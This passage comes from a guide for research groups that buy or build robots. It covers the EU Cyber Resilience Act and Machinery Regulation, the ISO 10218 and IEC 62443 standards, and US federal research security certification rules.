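A robot bought in 2026 will mostly stay outside the Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that products on the market before 11 December 2027 generally come under it only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty applies to these older products too, even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them, but the manufacturer doesn't have to search them for problems. A group planning to buy a robot in late 2027 could gain better legal protection by waiting a few weeks, if its project allows, and should ask when the manufacturer placed that particular unit on the market.

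From the end of 2027, authorities will be able to make a manufacturer remove a serious risk from a product, or withdraw or recall it. How strictly they will interpret the rules is still unclear. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on 27 July 2026, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with physical danger. According to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*, a machine's control system must not create a dangerous situation when a malicious third party interferes with it. This fills part of the gap left by CVSS, because the test is whether someone could get hurt.

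The regulation excludes machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A one-off gripper that a group builds for a six-month experiment might qualify. A standard industrial arm bought by a university is not exempt, because its manufacturer did not design it for that purpose. A group that builds a permanent robot for its own use may itself count as the manufacturer. The group should ask the university's safety office before January whether the exclusion applies, because that depends on how the group designed the machine and how long it will use it.

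### Standards and contracts

ISO 10218:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots, is binding only when a contract, an insurer or a national rule requires it. An arm that met the previous edition did not become illegal in 2025. The first part of the standard is for robot manufacturers, and the second is for those who combine a robot with tools, fences and other equipment. Universities often do this work themselves without realising it.

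IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing industrial control systems, with separate parts for owners, installers and manufacturers. One of its central ideas is dividing a network into zones, as described earlier. The series is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The series also defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental misuse, level 2 someone with simple methods and general skills, level 3 someone with specific knowledge of control systems, and level 4 a similar attacker with far greater resources. AI agents may make this scale harder to use, because a person with general skills might get the specific knowledge from a model. A laboratory that chose level 2 because nobody nearby understood robots should reconsider. Few research groups need the whole series, but a buyer can ask a manufacturer which part it follows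 and who checked that it does.

### US funding conditions

Under White House guidelines from July 2024, US universities and other research organisations that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must certify to the funding agencies that they run a research security programme that includes cybersecurity. The institution makes this certification, not the individual researcher.

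The guidelines give universities one year to put a cybersecurity programme in place after NIST publishes the final version of its cybersecurity resource for research institutions. The August 2023 draft by LaSalle and colleagues, NIST IR 8481, did not start that one-year period. The research office should check the current status of IR 8481 on NIST's website before signing anything. It should also ask each funding agency which terms now apply, since agencies can introduce the guidelines on different dates.

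A university can truthfully certify its programme while one of its robots still has an open ROS master, so the certificate doesn't replace the tests. Individual grants may set stricter conditions, such as those for controlled defence information. If a robot can't support the authentication a grant requires, the lead researcher should ask the funder for a written exception before accepting the money, and propose an isolated network instead.
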